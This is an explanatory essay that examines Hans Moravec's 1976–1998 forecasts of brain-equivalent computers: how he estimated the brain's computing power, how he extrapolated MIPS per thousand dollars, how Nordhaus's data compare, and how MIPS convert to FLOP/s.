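# Moravec's forecasts of brain-equivalent computers compared with what computing came to cost

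## What did Moravec forecast, and how did he estimate the brain's computing power?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later Carnegie Mellon, published a series of forecasts between 1976 and 1998 of the year in which a computer would match the processing power of the human brain. The two that people still argue about are in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and his paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In the paper, he estimated that a computer would have to carry out 100 trillion instructions a second to do the brain's work, and he expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

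Moravec's method changed little from one forecast to the next. He estimated how many instructions a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. He then extended the past trend in how much computing a fixed sum of money bought, to find the year it would reach that figure. So each forecast combines a claim about how fast computing will get cheaper with a claim about how much computing a brain does. He also claimed that machines with human abilities would follow once researchers could afford enough hardware. Readers often treat these three claims as one, but any of them can be wrong while the others are right. If the brain turned out to need a thousand times more computing than Moravec thought, his date would be too early even if his cost curve were exactly right. It would be ten years early if computing per dollar doubled every year, and twenty if it doubled every two.

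Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so MIPS measures how quickly a general-purpose computer (one that runs any program at roughly its rated speed) does ordinary work. The PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories in the 1970s, ran at about 1 MIPS. Makers of supercomputers and AI chips use FLOP/s instead. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. A teraflop machine does 10^12, a petaflop machine 10^15 and an exaflop machine 10^18. Moravec's "teraops" are 10^12 operations a second, or a million MIPS. Converting MIPS to FLOP/s is harder and needs separate treatment. Price-performance is speed per unit of money, here usually per thousand dollars. The doubling time is how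 long a steadily growing quantity takes to double, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### The forecasts, 1976 to 1998

Moravec came to the question through his work on robot vision at Stanford, where he was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. He wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that the program needed several minutes of computing for each frame, so it could take hours to find out whether a change to the code had helped. He concluded that the machines were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow for the things human nervous systems do best. This opinion was unpopular. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

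In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) Moravec derived the shortfall in two ways, one of which used vision. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he gave each image a million points, one for each fibre of the optic nerve. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, so he estimated that the visual system performs 10,000 such operations a second. A carefully hand-written PDP-10 program needed at least 160 seconds to perform one operation on a million-point image, which makes the PDP-10 too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec then divided by ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

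Moravec's other estimate used information theory. He treated the brain as 40 billion switches, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and got 40 trillion bits a second. The same method gave at most about 10 million bits a second for a PDP-10. He called the ratio "about a million", although the figures give four million, but he did not claim to be precise. A million PDP-10s could execute about 10^12 instructions a second, and he used that figure for the brain throughout the rest of the decade.

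Moravec then estimated what such a machine would cost. In 1976, a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost a thousand dollars when bought in quantity, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, because microprocessors were moving into mass-market products, and tenfold in the five years after that. This thousandfold drop would bring the price of human equivalence to a million dollars by about 1986. By his own later figures, the forecast was far too optimistic. In the 1998 paper he wrote that 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars then bought a thousandth of the speed he had forecast for 1986.

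Two years after the first essay, he was more cautious about the hardware. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) kept his estimate of the brain's computing power but returned to the steady trend since the 1950s, in which computing became ten times cheaper every five years. Matching a brain in 1978 would have taken 10,000 supercomputers costing a hundred billion dollars in total, which he called "an offer easily refused". At that rate, the cost would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, to $10 million by the start of the new century. He added that specialised circuits, which waste less of their capacity than a general-purpose computer, might bring the price down to a year's salary in the same period.

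In *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the brain figure to 10 teraops. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the historical rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) repeated the estimate in terms of the Cray 2, then among the world's fastest machines, equating one Cray 2 to a retina and ten thousand to a brain. He estimated that hardware would take a little under fifty years to match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence.

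By 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS. The fastest experimental supercomputers of that year could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of his estimate, and cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought that their successors "a decade hence" would be "more than powerful enough", but he did not expect anybody to use them to imitate one person when there are millions of people, and when physicists have simulations that nothing else can run. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, for example when the computing part cost about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s, and later in the paper he forecast that home computers would reach the full 100 million MIPS "before 2030".

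| Source | Brain figure (instructions a second) | Machine and price | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | Many linked processors, $1 million | In ten years, about 1986 |
| Moravec, 1978 | about 10^12 | "At great cost" | In a decade, about 1988 |
| | | General-purpose computer, $10 million | By the 21st century |
| | | With specialised circuits, a year's salary | Within twenty years, about 1998 |
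| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 (10 teraops) | Supercomputer, $10 million | Before 2010 |
| | | Personal computer, $1,000 | By 2030 |
| Moravec, 1991 | 10^13 | No price | In less than fifty years, before about 2041 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 (100 million MIPS) | Supercomputer, tens of millions of dollars | "A decade hence", about 2008 |
| | | Cheap machine, about $1,000 | The 2020s |
| | | Home computer | Before 2030 |

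Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but his date for a $1,000 machine that could match it stayed at about 2030. He could keep the date because he had also revised the cost trend. *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter in the book that followed *Mind Children*, describes computer power as doubling every two years up to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence for either brain estimate on its own, since the higher estimate with a faster trend gives about the same date as the lower one with a slower trend.

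Moravec's own short history of these forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), gives the same brain figures as the original texts (10^12, then 10^13, then 10^14) but some different prices. He remembered the 1970s proposal as an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a million linked microprocessors, ten years of work and a budget of "a few billion dollars", whereas the 1976 essay gives a million dollars. He also says he first wrote the idea up in 1974, so the billions may belong to that earlier version. He remembered *Mind Children* as forecasting a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, but the book forecasts a $1,000 one by 2030. This second mismatch hardly matters, because he was then assuming a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, which would cut the price tenfold in about seven years. A brain-equivalent machine costing $1,000 in 2030 would have cost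 $10,000 in about 2023, which is within the range he remembered.

### From a retina to a whole brain

Moravec started his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina. He chose it because neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and because robot builders had written programs that do a similar job. He described it as a sheet of tissue less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed layers of intermediate cells, which feed the ganglion cells, whose million outgoing fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light across space or over time within one patch of the image, so in effect the retina sends the brain a million detections of edges and motion for every image.

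Computer-vision programs look for edges and motion too, and Moravec knew what they cost to run. The estimate then takes three multiplications:

- A vision program spends about 100 instructions on one detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
- The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

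These are all round numbers. A sheet one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only 30,000 times bigger. The factor of 100,000 requires a retina about a third of that size, which is possible but not certain given the description "less than a centimetre square". A later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, scales by weight instead, from 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain to "almost 100 million" for the 1,500 grams of a human one, though the product is 75 million. Discrepancies of this size matter little for the forecast, because a factor of three shifts the date by between one and a half and three years at the doubling times Moravec used.

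Moravec's estimate depends much more on the multiplication by 100,000 than on the rounding. The multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and no one had a way to check this for the parts that handle language or planning. In an essay on the website Edge, he acknowledged that most of the brain was mysterious and said only that its neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system. Other researchers have started from synapses or detailed simulations and reached higher numbers, which would push back the dates he forecast.

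Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, offered one cross-check of his speed estimate, based on the brain's memory. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, or 100 million megabytes in all. He observed that computers have had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed throughout their history, and his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain fits the same ratio. But the match is only suggestive, because the ratio in computers comes from what customers will pay for. Moravec explained this with the example of early Macintoshes, which felt cramped with too little memory and sluggish with too much. He also listed machines that depart widely from the ratio, such as video processors and security cameras. A tenfold mismatch in either direction would therefore not have counted much against his estimate.

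### Neurons or volume

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec also started from a retina performing a billion operations a second, but his estimate for the whole brain was a tenth of his later one. By his 2004 account, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons in the book and by volume in the later work, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

This explains the direction of the change but does not quite reproduce the number. With the counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is 1,000, and a strict neuron count gives 10^12 operations a second. The 1988 figure of 10^13 needs a ratio of 10,000. In the exchange that Robin Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, another commentator, Anders Sandberg, put the ratio anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000, on the ground that the brain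 has between 10^11 and 10^12 neurons. The top of his range matches *Mind Children*. (Sandberg went on to say that 100 million MIPS might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because a smaller multiplier makes for a smaller brain figure, and on this argument Moravec's number is too large.)

Moravec defended his use of volume by appealing to evolution. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron of twice the size, and natural selection can produce either. He therefore expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. He granted that the retina is atypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computational equivalent for one.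 He also could not tell whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision is vital, so evolution may have packed it unusually densely, which would make 100 million MIPS an overestimate. Or the rest of the brain, which need not be transparent, may have found better arrangements, which would make it an underestimate.

I would not call the argument conclusive, and neither did he.

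A strict neuron count and a volume count differ by a factor of a hundred, though, which takes about seven years to cover at one doubling a year and about thirteen at one every two years.

### What the figure measures

Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each. Moravec pointed out that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. He was estimating the computing power needed by very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish, without imitating each cell. By his estimate, the program for one such group would need 1 MIPS, about the speed of a PDP-10.

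The retina calculation already works this way. The 100 instructions for an edge detection are what a program needs to get the same answer as the retina, regardless of how many cells the retina uses. When Sandberg proposed counting signals between neurons, Moravec replied that the final computation is what matters, "not the fuss in doing it". The estimate for copying a particular brain in software, cell by cell, is much larger. The 1998 figure also depends on programmers, or learning programs, finding code as efficient for the rest of the brain as robot builders had found for edges. In 1998 nobody had written such code for most of the brain.

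### The check from Deep Blue

Moravec drew a second line of evidence from chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 trillion instructions a second to keep up. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS. That figure applied only to chess, and he rated Deep Blue's general-purpose power at about a thousand MIPS.

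Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess, which evolution did not prepare people to play, he and Deep Blue should have been about equal, as they were. Moravec found this fraction plausible and took the match as support for his retina-based estimate.

This support is weak, because no one has measured the 1/30. With the 1988 brain figure the fraction would be about a third, and with a brain ten times more powerful than the 1998 figure it would be 1/300. The match doesn't seem to show which fraction is right. The comparison works better as a lower bound. Kasparov cannot have used more than his whole brain, so if Deep Blue's search is a fair measure of the work he did, a brain is worth at least 3 million MIPS. The 1970s estimate of 1 million MIPS is below this. But Deep Blue won by searching enormous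 numbers of positions, which is not how grandmasters play, so even the lower bound assumes that two very different ways of choosing a move take the same amount of computing.

### From hardware to AI

This arithmetic doesn't show that a brain-equivalent computer would think. Moravec based that claim on the record of robotics and related fields, where he saw performance rise with the speed of the machines. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line in live video, 10 MIPS to track complicated grey patches, as guided missiles do, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of the surroundings, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. He thought AI progressed slowly in its early decades because researchers bought ever cheaper computers instead of ever faster ones from 1960 to 1990, so their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS.

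McCarthy had rejected the link from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the current ideas of AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought the computers of 1976 could do it with good enough programs. Hanson made a narrower objection in 1998. He argued that many researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because those fields needed so much computing, and had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge. He asked why faster machines should help with the problems they had chosen.

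Moravec conceded part of this. He wrote that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a handful of researchers 100 teraops overnight, but he held that computer power set the pace under the conditions of 1998. He illustrated this with a toy model in which a workstation costing $100,000 a year starts at 100 MIPS and the cost of computing halves annually. A thousand researchers with one workstation each get human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reach 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with $10 million machines have the hardware in year 14, though he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. AI arrives with the hardware in this model because Moravec assumed it would. In the paper itself, he forecast the hardware for the 2020s but expected machines to overtake people at the last human strongholds, such as movement and social interaction, only within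 about half a century.

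## How did he build and extend the curve of MIPS per thousand dollars?

To estimate when 100 million MIPS would become affordable, Moravec needed to know how fast computing was getting cheaper. He collected the prices and speeds of calculating machines from the 1890s to 1997, worked out how many MIPS a thousand dollars bought with each, and plotted the results by year. His chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, with each major division marking a thousandfold increase, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Moravec's points curved upward, and he concluded that progress was speeding up.

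### The list of machines

The list that Moravec published with the 1998 paper has 134 rows, although the chart's heading refers to 150 computers. Each row gives a machine's year, its price at the time and in 1997 dollars, its memory, its speed in MIPS and its MIPS per thousand 1997 dollars. One of the earliest entries is a person calculating by hand in 1892, at about one instruction every 84 seconds. The last is the Gateway G6-200, a 1997 personal computer.

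| Machine | Year | Price then | Price in 1997 dollars | MIPS | MIPS per $1,000 (1997 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1892 | $8,500 | $142,000 | 1.2 × 10^-8 | 8.4 × 10^-11 |
| ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 1946 | $600,000 | $4.33 million | 0.0029 | 6.7 × 10^-7 |
| PDP-10 | 1968 | $500,000 | $2.19 million | 0.66 | 0.0003 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer | 1976 | $10 million | $24.5 million | 150 | 0.0061 |
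| Apple II, a home computer | 1977 | $1,300 | $3,020 | 0.02 | 0.0066 |
| Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | $2,950 | $2,950 | 350 | 119 |

The Cray-1 and the Apple II gave almost the same computing per dollar, although the Cray-1 cost 8,000 times as much. In most years the machines on Moravec's list differed far more. In 1960, the PDP-1 offered 160 times as much computing per dollar as the IBM 1620. By 1996 the best machine offered only twice as much as the worst. Moravec (1998), in the caption to his chart in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, attributed the narrowing to competition, which drove poor performers off the market more quickly.

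The choice of machines probably also explains some of the narrower spread among later computers. A computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994, years that account for 45 of the 134 rows. Most of these machines are desktops. No machine listed after 1990 costs more than about $11,000 in 1997 dollars, whereas the rows for earlier decades mix supercomputers, office mainframes, laboratory minicomputers and home computers. Desktops would differ less from one another than machines in that mixture, regardless of competition.

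The changing mix of machines may also have steepened the curve. In the 1980s small machines usually gave more computing per dollar than large ones. A cheap PC of 1986, the MIT XT-8, gave 17 times as much computing per dollar as that year's VAX 8650 minicomputer. As large machines dropped out of the list, average computing per dollar would have risen faster than it did for any one kind of machine.

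Another problem is that some of the early machines hardly had a price. Moravec listed Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Babbage never completed, under 1910 at a million dollars. He listed Colossus, the British codebreaking machine, at $100,000, though nobody could buy one. These entries affect the shape of the curve over the whole century but matter very little for a forecast made from the 1990s.

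### One scale for speed

No single test program could run on all these machines. MIPS ratings came into general use only in the 1980s, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), so earlier analysts had to build a measure of speed from a machine's technical characteristics. Moravec did this in an appendix to *Mind Children*. He treated a computer as a device that produces information, and estimated how many bits each instruction could deliver and how long an average instruction took. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives the formula as:

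power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The top line of the formula estimates the information in one instruction. Word length is the number of bits a machine handles at a time. A longer word or a larger memory makes the result of an instruction harder to predict, which in information theory means the instruction carries more information. Memory enters through a logarithm, so doubling it adds only one bit. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The formula needs only figures that manufacturers published for nearly every computer since 1940, and it ignores everything else a machine does.

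For recent machines, Moravec converted scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test programs, to MIPS. One point on SPEC-92 counted as 1 MIPS, one point on its successor SPEC-95 as 40, and one point on MacBench as 0.66. A SPEC-95 score of 8.75 would give 350 MIPS, the Gateway's rating.

The MIPS in the list measure speed relative to the VAX 11/780, a 1977 minicomputer rated by industry convention at 1 MIPS, rather than counting instructions. A benchmark rating of 350 MIPS means 350 times as fast as the VAX. Moravec's brain figure, however, starts from the number of instructions that a vision program executes. He treated the two as the same unit, which is harmless if they differ by a factor of two or so.

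In the 1998 exchange that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg raised the general problem that MIPS depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design. Some processors have a few dozen simple instructions and others have hundreds of more elaborate ones, so the same work can take more instructions on one than on another. Sandberg thought MIPS probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but he doubted that it gave useful information about very different systems. He accepted it anyway because he had nothing better and estimates of this kind are good only to an order of magnitude.

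Moravec replied that he used MIPS as "a convenient common notation". His benchmarks tested calculation, memory and other parts of a machine together, and they usually agreed to within a factor of two. This is a fair defence of the rows for the 1990s, where the machines are alike, but it doesn't answer Sandberg's doubt about very different systems. Moravec himself had run into this problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS for the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent so long passing data to one another.

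Nordhaus tested how much the choice of measure matters. He rated 30 personal computers sold between December 1998 and November 1999 on two benchmarks for ordinary office programs. The scores agreed closely from machine to machine, but performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on the other. From 1992 to 2002, it improved by 52 percent a year on one PC benchmark and 62 percent on his own measure. These rates are logarithmic, so 69 percent a year means doubling every year. At 52 percent a year, computers would reach Moravec's target about 26 years after the Gateway, and at 62 percent, about 22 years after it.

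Another of Nordhaus's tests was more reassuring. A colleague timed a Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Nordhaus put the times into Moravec's formula and found the machine 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus's own index, which links different benchmarks in a chain from the nineteenth century onwards, gave 410 billion. Linking the benchmarks had therefore not introduced a large error, at least for plain arithmetic.

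### What counts as the price

Moravec divided speed by the price of the whole machine. The Shape of Code points out that for much of the period most users rented computer time, so they did not pay that price. Nordhaus instead estimated the cost of running a machine for 2,000 hours a year, including interest, depreciation and operating expenses. The difference matters for early computers, whose operating costs were a substantial part of the total.

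The whole machine also includes more and more that has nothing to do with calculating. In Nordhaus's example, a Dell personal computer cost $809 in late 2005, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest went on disk drives, the case, software and assembly, which get cheaper more slowly than processors. He estimated that leaving out such extras would raise the annual fall in price between 1965 and 2005 from 45 percent to 48 percent. Moravec's curve therefore probably slightly understates how fast calculation itself got cheaper.

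Adjusting for inflation makes the improvement look faster. In the 21 years from the Cray-1 to the Gateway, computing per dollar doubled about 14 times in constant dollars, or roughly every 18 months, and about 13 times in the dollars of the day, or roughly every 19 months. The thousand dollars in Moravec's forecast are 1997 dollars, so the equivalent sum in 2020s money is larger.

The doubling rate matters far more to the extrapolation than these problems, none of which could shift its starting point by much more than a factor of two or three (between one and two doublings).

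### Working out the date

In Moravec's figures, the doubling time shrank from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and then to one year. The Gateway gave 119 MIPS per thousand dollars. Reaching 100 million would take an 840,000-fold increase, or 19.7 doublings. Counting from 1997, the increase would be complete in about 2017 if doubling takes one year, 2026 if it takes 18 months, and 2036 if it takes two years.

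Moravec's published dates are later than his fastest rate implies. He wrote in the 1998 paper that "at the present rate" computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, but he put the present rate at one doubling a year, which leads to 2017. His other date, "before 2030" for home computers, needs only one doubling every 20 months. He also allowed extra time in his later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he described the personal computers of 1999 as a millionfold too weak and expected "two or three decades more at the present pace" to close the gap. A millionfold increase at one doubling a year takes twenty years. He was less careful in his 1998 replies to commentators, where he spoke of working patiently towards "AI around 2020".

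The 1998 paper has an intermediate milestone that allows even more time. Moravec expected existing manufacturing methods to last about another decade and to produce chips with over 100,000 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would then take another thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. If such chips arrived in about 2008 and brain-equivalent home computers by 2030, each doubling could take more than two years, slower than any rate he had reported since the war. Some of that time would be needed for prices to fall, because the first milestone is an expensive chip and the second is a cheap computer.

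He was right to be cautious, because the evidence for a one-year doubling time is thin. The list has seven rows after 1994, and only one of them is for 1997. The doubling time is about 12 months from the middle machine of 1994, which gave 15.6 MIPS per thousand dollars, to the Gateway. But it is 16 months if the starting point is the middle machine of 1990, which gave 3.1. Stopping at the middle machine of 1996, to avoid relying on the Gateway, makes it 18 months, the same rate Moravec gave for the 1980s. Over the whole electronic era in his list, from ENIAC to the Gateway, the average is 22 months, which would put the brain-equivalent machine in about 2034.

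### Why he expected the trend to last

Moravec expected the trend to continue because engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s the smallest features on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Experienced engineers wrote that heat, stray radiation and random variation in the material would soon stop the shrinking. Chip makers then changed the light, materials and designs, and progress sped up. Moravec argued that many of the solutions had been waiting in research laboratories for years, until the industry had enough reason to pay for them.

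In 1996 a new round of articles appeared about the limits to chip progress. Chip features were nearing 0.1 micrometres, where electrons would start to leak through the barriers between them, and a new factory cost about a billion dollars. Moravec thought the cost was a sign of fierce competition, since cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers. His answer to the physical limit was experimental components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink. He thought these would begin to appear in chips towards the end of the following decade, and that progress might then become even faster.

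This is a reasonable argument against the claim that progress was about to stop. It gives much less support to any particular doubling time, which the forecast depends on, because an industry can keep overcoming obstacles and still take twice as long over each one. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

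### An upward bend or a series of straight lines

Moravec described the growth as "faster than exponential". Sandberg tried to fit the published data to a hyperbolic curve, which rises so fast that it becomes infinite at a definite date. He reported that the data seemed to be "just superexponential", meaning that they grew faster than exponentially but did not appear to be heading for infinity at any such date. Moravec did not address this in his reply.

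The forecast depends on how the curve bends. If doubling times were shrinking steadily, 2017 would be too late a date, because the later doublings would take less than a year each. If the curve is instead a series of straight stretches with different slopes, the latest stretch shows only how fast computing power per dollar was growing in 1997.

The first part of the curve doesn't fit Moravec's description very well. He wrote that mechanical calculators increased the speed of calculation a thousandfold over hand methods between 1900 and 1940. In his own list, the fastest machine of 1941, Konrad Zuse's Z3, was about 170 times as fast as a person and gave about 50 times as much computing per dollar. A thousandfold gain appears only with Colossus, an electronic machine, in 1943.

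Nordhaus said in *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of his study, that Moravec's work had inspired it. But he found little documentation for Moravec's data and some errors, so he set out to check every entry against original sources. He used United States Army manuals for the computers of 1945 to 1961 and a separate collection for recent ones. The 2002 version covers 187 devices and the 2007 version 253. He found that speed increased 2 trillion times and the price of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006.

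He also estimated how fast the price fell in each decade. The doubling times in the table follow from his rates.

| Period | Fall in the price of computing (logarithmic percent a year) | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
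| 1985–1995 | 74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 14 months |

Progress began abruptly in the mid-1940s, slowed for the next four decades, jumped in the mid-1980s and then eased a little. The easing after 1995 is not statistically significant, but there is no sign of the further acceleration that an upward-bending curve requires. Averaged over longer periods, Nordhaus's rates are much closer to Moravec's. He gives 37 percent a year for 1945 to 1980, a doubling every 22 or 23 months, and 64 percent after 1980, a doubling every 13 months. Moravec's account of shortening doubling times is therefore a fair summary of the two long periods, though it smooths over the slow years around 1980.

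The dates of the turning points are less certain than they appear in the table. Nordhaus allowed the trend to change only once every ten years. In 2002, using the first year of each decade, he found changes in 1940, 1960 and 1980. In 2007 he moved the possible changes to the middle of each decade, and the clearest were in 1945 and 1985. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

Nordhaus's agreement with Moravec is not wholly independent evidence, because much of the data in the 2001 version of Nordhaus's work came from *Mind Children*, according to the AI Impacts wiki. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also drew on Moravec's list for his chart *Exponential Growth of Computing*. These three well-known curves of computing per dollar therefore share many of the same early machines, although Nordhaus at least went back to the sources. *Trends in the cost of computing*,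 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that the vertical scale of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 version seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude compared with Moravec's. An error like that leaves the rate of progress unchanged because it shifts every point by the same factor.

If Moravec's extrapolation from the Gateway is redone with Nordhaus's rates, the rate for 1995 to 2006 gives a date of about 2020 for a brain-equivalent computer, and the rate for 1975 to 1985 gives about 2060. Nordhaus's average since 1945, 45 percent a year, gives 2027, within the decade Moravec named.

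## How can MIPS be compared with the FLOP/s of later machines?

Moravec's curve and his estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, are both in MIPS, but supercomputers and GPUs are rated in FLOP/s. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many identical arithmetic operations at once and is now the standard hardware for AI.) Checking the forecast against these machines requires deciding how many FLOP/s are equivalent to 100 million MIPS. There is no exact answer, because the two units count different things and a single machine can have FLOP/s ratings a thousandfold apart.

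### Instructions and operations

Most instructions in an ordinary program fetch numbers from memory, store results, add whole numbers or branch (jump to another part of the program depending on a result). A minority are floating-point operations, which do arithmetic on fractional numbers. A 2001 computer design course at the University of Washington gave example measurements for two programs. In GCC, which translates source code into machine instructions, 33 percent of instructions moved data to or from memory, 16 percent were branches and none were floating-point operations. In SPICE, which simulates electronic circuits, 17 percent were floating-point operations.

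A processor's MIPS rating depends on the program it runs. In the same measurements, a floating-point division took 19 clock cycles on average and an integer addition about one, so SPICE needed about 2.1 cycles per instruction and GCC about 1.3. A processor that ran GCC at 100 MIPS would run SPICE at about 59 MIPS and do only 10 million FLOP a second.

GPUs do many operations for each instruction. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip made of many blocks of arithmetic units. Each block issues one instruction to a group of threads, and each thread applies it to its own data. The usual instruction is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and so counts as two FLOP. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that work on small matrices. A first-generation Tensor Core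 multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one clock cycle. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiply-accumulates, so a cycle contains 64 of them, or 128 FLOP. If each cycle counted as one instruction, a Tensor Core running at a billion cycles a second would do 1,000 MIPS and 128 billion FLOP/s.

### The fitted conversion

Sandberg, who complained in 1998 that MIPS was a poor measure, helped to fit a conversion ten years later. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed one for *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap for simulating a brain in software. They took computers that had ratings in both units, plotted one rating against the other on logarithmic scales and fitted a line:

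MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

MFLOPS are millions of FLOP/s. Because the exponent is a little below one, MFLOPS rise only about 7.8 times when MIPS rise tenfold.

In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an article for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) applied the formula to Moravec's chart. She noted that the roadmap has FLOPS in one place where its graph requires MFLOPS. She read the chart as putting a $1,000 machine at about 2.3 million MIPS in 2015. Raising 2.3 million to the power 0.89 gives about 460,000, and multiplying by 2.3 gives 1.06 million MFLOPS, or about one teraflop. The same steps convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS for the brain to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 30 teraflops.

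The formula is much less precise than it looks. The logarithms of MIPS and MFLOPS had a correlation of 0.79, so one accounted for only about 62 percent of the variation in the other. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that the formula's multiplying constant varied by at least a factor of a hundred between machines. Expensive computers seemed to deliver fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones, though few machines in the sample had a price and both ratings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an exponent of 0.8 was probably safe, but said it could exceed 1 if designers concentrated on numerical work, for example in graphics cards. At 100 million MIPS, an exponent of 0.8 gives 6 teraflops and an exponent of 1 gives 230. The data came from ordinary computers up to about 2007, which were far slower than that, so both figures also extrapolate well beyond the machines sampled.

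Counting one FLOP as one instruction is simpler and makes a brain-equivalent machine 100 teraflops. That is about three times the figure from the fitted line, which is less than two doublings and well within the scatter. In the SPICE figures, the processor executed about six instructions for every FLOP, so this rule may even underrate machines with FLOP/s ratings, provided they reach their rated speeds on real programs.

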